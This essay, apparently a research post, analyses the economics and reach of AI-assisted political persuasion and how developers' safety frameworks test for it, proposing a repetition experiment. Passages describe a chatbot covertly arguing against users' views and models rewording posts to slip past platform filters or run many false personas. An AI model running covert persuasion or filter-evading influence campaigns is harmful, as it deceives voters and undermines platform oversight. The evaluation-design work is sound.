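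If a share d of the advertisement's effect survives, its cost per persuaded person is $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × d), or $1 ÷ d. That is $100 when d is 1 per cent and about $7 when d is 14 per cent. The advertisement is cheaper than every chatbot method once d exceeds about 2 per cent. The calculation uses practitioners' estimate of $50 per thousand views, and Google's own figures of $2.70 to $8.10 would make the advertisement cheaper still. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that chatbots are cheaper.

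Running the AI accounted for about 5 cents of the chatbot's $3.68 cost, and nearly all the rest went on finding someone willing to talk. Making the AI free would therefore only cut the cost per persuaded person from $74 to about $73, whereas making the chatbot 1.5 times as persuasive would cut it to about $49.

Getting large numbers of people to chat is harder still. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters. Those who chatted on Meta also seemed less engaged than Prolific's paid participants. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that participants knew they were in a scientific study, which may have made the AI seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot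 would.

### Cheap content and scarce attention

Extra output changes the result of the impact formula only if it reaches more people or makes them see a claim more often. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will keep consuming little political news however much AI writes, and that public opinion will remain hard to change durably at scale. They think AI will matter most by making production and monitoring easier for actors with few resources, and by letting states that control AI development build their preferred narratives into it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise says that being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention.

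These are forecasts, though the small audiences for most AI content so far are consistent with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues from the lack of real-world evidence that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over. That lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because an ordinary opinion poll could not detect a campaign that moved the public by a few tenths of a point.

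Campaigns are also trying to reach people who would never respond to an advertisement for a political chatbot. Some now use AI to exchange text messages with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Others try to influence the chatbots that voters already use. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the technology chief of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, says candidates have immense control over chatbots' answers about them. He has an interest in making that claim because his team has built a system to influence those answers.

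A chatbot that people already use can reach them without recruitment, but it may persuade them much less than an openly persuasive conversation would. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

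This is one of the few field tests of repeated AI persuasion, and it counts against the idea that many small nudges add up to a large change. But the subject had to come up naturally, so some people may have seldom seen the arguments. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. By the same formula, a tiny effect could matter if it reached every user. If a million people use a chatbot, moving all of them by 0.034 standard deviations has a total impact of 34,000. If 0.9 per cent agree to an open conversation, as on Meta, about 9,000 people move by 0.36, for a total of roughly 3,200. Quiet persuasion would have about ten times the impact if its effect is real, but in groups of about a thousand people, an estimate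 as small as 0.034 could easily be chance. Only someone able to change what the chatbot says to all its users could attempt quiet persuasion on this scale, which fits the concern of Nyhan and colleagues about state control better than the fear of a flood of posts.

### Ten thousand conversations against ten million views

Suppose one operator holds 10,000 conversations that each move a person by 10 points, roughly the effect found in experiments on AI persuasion. Another shows 10 million people a post that moves each by 0.1 points. The conversations move people by 100,000 points in total and the post by 1,000,000, so the post has ten times the total effect even though its effect per person is a hundredth as large.

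The 0.1-point figure is an assumption, but not an outlandish one. In the survey experiments by Coppock and colleagues, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by about 1.2 points, converted to a 100-point scale. If 14 per cent of that effect remains outside a survey, it is 0.17 points. If only 1 per cent remains, it is 0.012 points, and ten million views would have about the same impact as the conversations.

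The gap narrows as the effects fade. About 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remains after a month, which leaves 40,000 person-points. If the post's effect fades like the truth effect for trivia, a fifth remains, which leaves 200,000. The post's total effect stays larger as long as more than 4 per cent of it remains. If it faded as fast as the effect of the Texas television advertisements, the conversations would have the larger total effect.

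How the views are distributed makes an even larger difference. The 10 million views could come from 10 million people or from a small group who see the post constantly. On the logarithmic curve from laboratory experiments on repetition, the effect of k exposures as a multiple of the effect of one is:

g(k) = log₂(1 + k)

Ten exposures then have 3.5 times the effect of one, so showing the post to one person ten times achieves about a third as much as showing it to ten people once. The measured averages favour reach more strongly still. In both of Hassan and Barber's experiments, nine exposures had only about 1.8 times the effect of one. Applying the curve to the 10 million views gives these totals:

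| People who see the post | Views per person | Effect per person (points) | Total impact (person-points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.35 | 346,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.67 | 67,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 |

The post has less effect than the 10,000 conversations if the same number of views comes from fewer than about 170,000 people. A campaign could therefore report a very large number of views and still have less effect than a modest number of conversations.

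The curve is based on trivia, and the table may underestimate the effect of exposures spread over months, since later exposures could restore an effect as it fades. This is hard to measure directly. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week, but calculated that detecting how the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media accumulate would take an unrealistic number of participants.

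Repetition also becomes more useful when a campaign runs out of new people to reach. In a town with 20,000 voters, showing everyone the post once produces 2,000 person-points, and showing it to everyone a hundred times produces about 13,300. Matching the 13,300 would take about 1,330 conversations, but the operator would get about 180 if residents accepted invitations to chat at the rate seen on Meta.

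## How tests of AI persuasion risk could count repetition

A campaign can have a large total effect even if each exposure has very little, because it can repeat a message to the same person, use many apparent speakers and reach many people. A developer that tests only one exposure could therefore approve a model that makes such campaigns easier to run.

### What developers and regulators measure now

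Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably result. The word "interactions" could cover months of conversations. But *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the level as concerning direct interactions between people and AI, which would exclude posts that an operator writes with the model and publishes elsewhere.

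Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a single-conversation test of persuasion with 610 people in the UK. Some chatted with a model instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results were not close to the alert threshold that triggers a closer review.

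*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model about public policy, investments or food supplements. In the same session, they gave a final opinion and could act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus. The researchers state that they did not assess the use of AI to make content for other kinds of influence campaign.

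Google calls its manipulation level exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is still early. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach this level, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. If the harm does develop slowly, a test that ends within one session is poorly suited to detecting it.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gradual change in public opinion would rarely fit that definition.

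OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the persuasion category with the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion had been one of the best things about the earlier version. The investigations look at whole campaigns, but only those that OpenAI detects, and they don't measure the campaigns' effect on people's beliefs.

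OpenAI may change this approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026, after two cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company was still using the framework to classify its Astra model on 1 September.

In a persuasion study Anthropic published in April 2024, people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading one written argument. A year later, thezvi noted that other labs' comparable safety frameworks did not include persuasion.

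The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering campaigns. Developers who sign it must assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, which the code describes as including influence on large populations. But the code lets developers choose the test, so a company could test only single conversations. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on harmful manipulation, and a developer's framework published by the evaluation organisation METR (2025) lists it alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

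| | Approach to persuasion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Threshold, with tests of new models | One conversation |
| OpenAI | Usage limits and misuse investigations | Campaigns found after release, but not their effect on beliefs |
| Anthropic | Study published in 2024 | One message |
| EU code of practice | Named systemic risk | Whatever the developer chooses to test |

### What a single session can show

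Single-session tests are good at isolating what the model adds. Google assigns people at random, and its flashcards are as one-sided as its chatbot, so the difference between the groups reflects the conversation and the model's own arguments, not just exposure to one side. A developer can repeat the test before each release to compare the new model with the old one, without data from any platform.

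These tests also measure effects on people, which are hard to infer from a model's behaviour. In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of its replies when its instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. Yet the two versions often had similar effects on people. Counting only manipulative replies would have suggested a large difference in influence.

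The same studies hint that the number of speakers may matter, although they weren't designed to test this. For food supplements, the flashcards were written as reviews from a focus group, so participants seemed to hear from several people. These flashcards were unusually persuasive, and one version of the chatbot strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the flashcards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have been more appealing than the analysts' views and search results on the other cards. The chatbot's health safeguards could also explain the result, and participants found the chatbot more repetitive on health than on the other subjects.

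### What a single session misses

A test that ends after one conversation can rate two models as equal even if one would build up more influence over time. Suppose that each moves opinion by 10 points, and that 40 per cent of one model's effect survives for a month but only 10 per cent of the other's. With one conversation a month, the formula for steady advertising, e ÷ (1 − r), where e is the effect of each conversation and r is the share that survives until the next, gives a long-run total of 16.7 points for the first model and 11.1 for the second.

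Single-session tests can also overstate the danger, because people may grow tired of a persuader who returns every week. A test of one exposure can't measure that irritation or show whether spacing exposures out restores a fading effect.

Conversation tests also leave out other parts of how an operator would use a model. One model might be better than another at rewording a claim so that filters miss the copies, or at keeping a hundred invented people consistent for months. Neither skill affects the score, because the participant knows of only one speaker. Participants also answer the questions within minutes, before they can forget who that speaker was. And because the experimenters supply the audience, the test can't measure how many people an operator could reach.

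### A better experiment

An experiment that varies repetition, argument quality and the number of speakers together could fill most of these gaps. It could run as follows.

1. Choose twelve obscure claims, and check with other people beforehand that almost nobody knows whether they are true.
2. Have the model write two sets of posts about each claim. The posts are the same length, but one set gives strong reasons and the other gives weak ones. Every post has new wording.
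3. Assign participants at random to eleven groups. Ten of the groups see each claim one, three or nine times, with strong or weak reasons. Where a claim appears three or nine times, the posts come either from one account or from a different account each time. A single exposure can have only one speaker, which is why there are ten combinations and not twelve. The eleventh group sees none of the claims.
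4. Show everyone a simulated social media feed of 20 posts a day for four weeks. In the groups with nine exposures, 108 of the 560 posts, or about one in five, are about the twelve claims. The other groups see unrelated posts instead, so everyone has the same amount to read.
5. Leave about three days between exposures to the same claim, and put the last one in the final three days for every group. Otherwise, a group might believe a claim more only because it saw the claim more recently.
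6. Tell participants that the accounts behind half of the claims are unreliable. This makes it possible to see whether belief in those claims rises as people forget the source.
7. On the day after the feed ends, ask about six of the claims. Participants rate how true each one is, estimate how many other people believe it, and make a choice with real money that depends on it.
8. Six months later, ask the same questions about the other six claims, and ask where participants saw them. Each claim is used only once because rating it is another exposure.

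The experiment would measure the effects of repetition and argument quality on the same scale. If nine posts with weak reasons raised belief more than one post with strong reasons, repetition would have had a larger effect than quality within the range tested. A twelfth group could discuss each claim once with the model, so that the results could be compared with those of existing tests.

A developer releasing a new model every few months could not repeat a seven-month experiment each time, but one experiment might be enough. If it showed that nine exposures have, for example, twice the effect of one, the developer could multiply each new model's single-exposure score by two. This shortcut works only if repetition multiplies the effect of strong and weak messages by the same factor, which the experiment would also test. OpenAI already plans a similar approach for the risks it tracks, running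 quick automated tests and occasionally checking them with deeper studies.

### How many participants it needs

The average effect of one repetition on belief in headlines is g = 0.17. The usual formula for comparing two groups of equal size is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ g²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80 per cent. To detect a g of 0.17, the test needs about 540 people per group, or about 1,090 in total.

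Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes many more people than testing one factor alone. Suppose repetition raises belief by 0.17 when the reasons are weak and not at all when they are strong. Detecting this means comparing two differences, each with its own chance error, so each of the four groups has to be twice as large as the groups in a two-group test of repetition alone. If strong reasons only halve the effect of repetition, the difference to detect is half as big, and the groups have to be four times as large again.

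| Comparison | Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure against none | 0.17 | 540 | 2 | 1,090 |
| Strong reasons cancel the effect of repetition | 0.17 | 1,090 | 4 | 4,340 |
| Strong reasons halve the effect of repetition | 0.085 | 4,340 | 4 | 17,400 |
| Nine exposures against three | 0.06 | 4,360 | 2 | 8,700 |

The last row uses Hassan and Barber's first experiment, in which going from three exposures to nine raised belief about a third as much as the first exposure did. A third of 0.17 is about 0.06.

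Eleven groups of 1,090 people come to about 12,000 participants. That is enough for the first two comparisons in the table and almost exactly enough for the last, which compares four groups that see the claims three times with four that see them nine times, about 4,360 people in each set. It is too few to show whether strong reasons halve the effect of repetition. If a third of participants dropped out before the final survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 18,000.

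These numbers are practical by the field's standards. Google's nine studies had 10,101 participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000, though each person took part for minutes, not weeks. The study Google used for Gemini 3 Pro's release was much smaller, with 421 people in the chatbot condition and 189 in the control group. It could reliably detect only differences of about 0.25 standard deviations or more, so a test of that size would probably miss the effect of one repetition.

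The calculation assumes that researchers average each person's ratings over several claims. Ratings of a single claim vary much more, which shrinks the headline effect to about 0.06 standard deviations, based on the Mannheim figures. An experiment with one claim per person would therefore need about eight times the number of people in the first row. Even six claims per survey may be too few to match the precision of studies that use dozens.

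Researchers often reduce the number of participants they need by asking for opinions before the experiment and adjusting for them. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, this roughly halves the sample needed. But asking people beforehand whether a claim is true would weaken the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Asking about related attitudes some weeks earlier would be safer, but the correlation would be lower, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces the sample by only a quarter.

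### Measures outside the laboratory

The experiment would show how belief changes with repetition, but not how much repetition a real campaign achieves. Researchers need audience data from platforms to measure that. The most useful figure is the number of people who saw a claim once, twice, three times and so on, because total views don't show how often each person saw it.

To produce this figure, someone has to decide which posts make the same claim. Software can group reworded posts by meaning. If the groups are too broad, two different stories about vaccines will count as one repeated claim, and if they are too narrow, every paraphrase will count as a new claim and the campaign will seem to involve no repetition. People would have to check a sample of the groups.

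Cost per exposure shows how far an operator could expand a campaign. It should include the cost of accounts and advertising as well as the AI. If an operator spends $500 on a campaign that gets 100,000 views, each view costs half a cent. If the platform removes enough posts to halve the views, each one costs a full cent. A developer could estimate how much a new model lowers this cost compared with an older one. For chatbot conversations, a new model would currently lower it very little, because nearly all the money goes on finding people willing to talk.

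A model that is better at rewording posts can reach more people because filters catch fewer of its posts. Suppose a filter removes 90 per cent of identical posts but only 20 per cent of reworded ones. Out of 10,000 posts, 1,000 would get through if they were identical and 8,000 if they were reworded. If each of those posts had the same audience, rewording would produce eight times as many exposures. Before releasing a new model, a developer could have it and the old model reword the same posts, then compare how many from each set get past several filters.

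The results should include how often each filter flags genuine posts. If a platform has a million posts and 1,000 belong to a campaign, a filter that catches 80 per cent of campaign posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 800 campaign posts and 9,990 genuine ones. Only about 7 per cent of the flagged posts would belong to the campaign, so the platform could not safely delete them all. Platforms can also look for accounts that behave alike, which better rewording doesn't hide.

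### Objections

Repeating falsehoods to thousands of people for a month could leave some of them believing what they were told. Akbulut and colleagues limited this danger by inventing the investment funds, supplements and non-profits in their studies, and by ending each session with an explanation and a compulsory quiz. A six-month follow-up makes it harder to protect participants this way, because explaining the claims before the final survey would spoil its results.

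Using true but little-known claims would avoid most of the problem. In the text-message experiment by Fazio and colleagues, repetition raised belief in true and false trivia equally, so true claims are a reasonable substitute. Researchers would learn less from them about falsehoods that readers could refute or that appeal to readers' political loyalties. To study those, researchers could randomly hide some posts from a campaign that is already circulating, so that participants see fewer falsehoods than they otherwise would.

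Getting data is harder, since hiding posts or counting repeated views usually requires a platform's help. Platforms may refuse because they want to protect users' privacy or because a bad result would embarrass them. Researchers can collect some data without that help. Eady and colleagues linked people's survey answers to their Twitter feeds, and other volunteers could share theirs. But volunteers may not include the small group who see a campaign most often. Platforms could publish counts of how many people saw a claim once, twice or more without releasing anyone's personal data.

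A developer might also argue that volume is a platform's responsibility, since a model doesn't control how many people see a post. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI may now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter or deal with it through its rules on model use.

The argument is right about reach, but a campaign's size also depends on things the developer controls or can measure. The developer decides whether its model will run a hundred false personas, and it can measure how well the model's paraphrases get past filters. Platforms are better placed to measure how often each person sees a claim. Neither can estimate a campaign's effect alone, so each would have to publish its part. Google's risk assessments can already include information from after a model's release, including the scale of the release and past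 incidents, so Google could add audience data without setting a new threshold.

A developer could still object that its new model adds nothing if free models already reword posts well enough to escape detection. If true, that is a fair reason not to delay a release, and the developer could check it by comparing the new model with those already available. The comparison would have to cover long-running personas as well as paraphrases, because a model could add much more to one than to the other.
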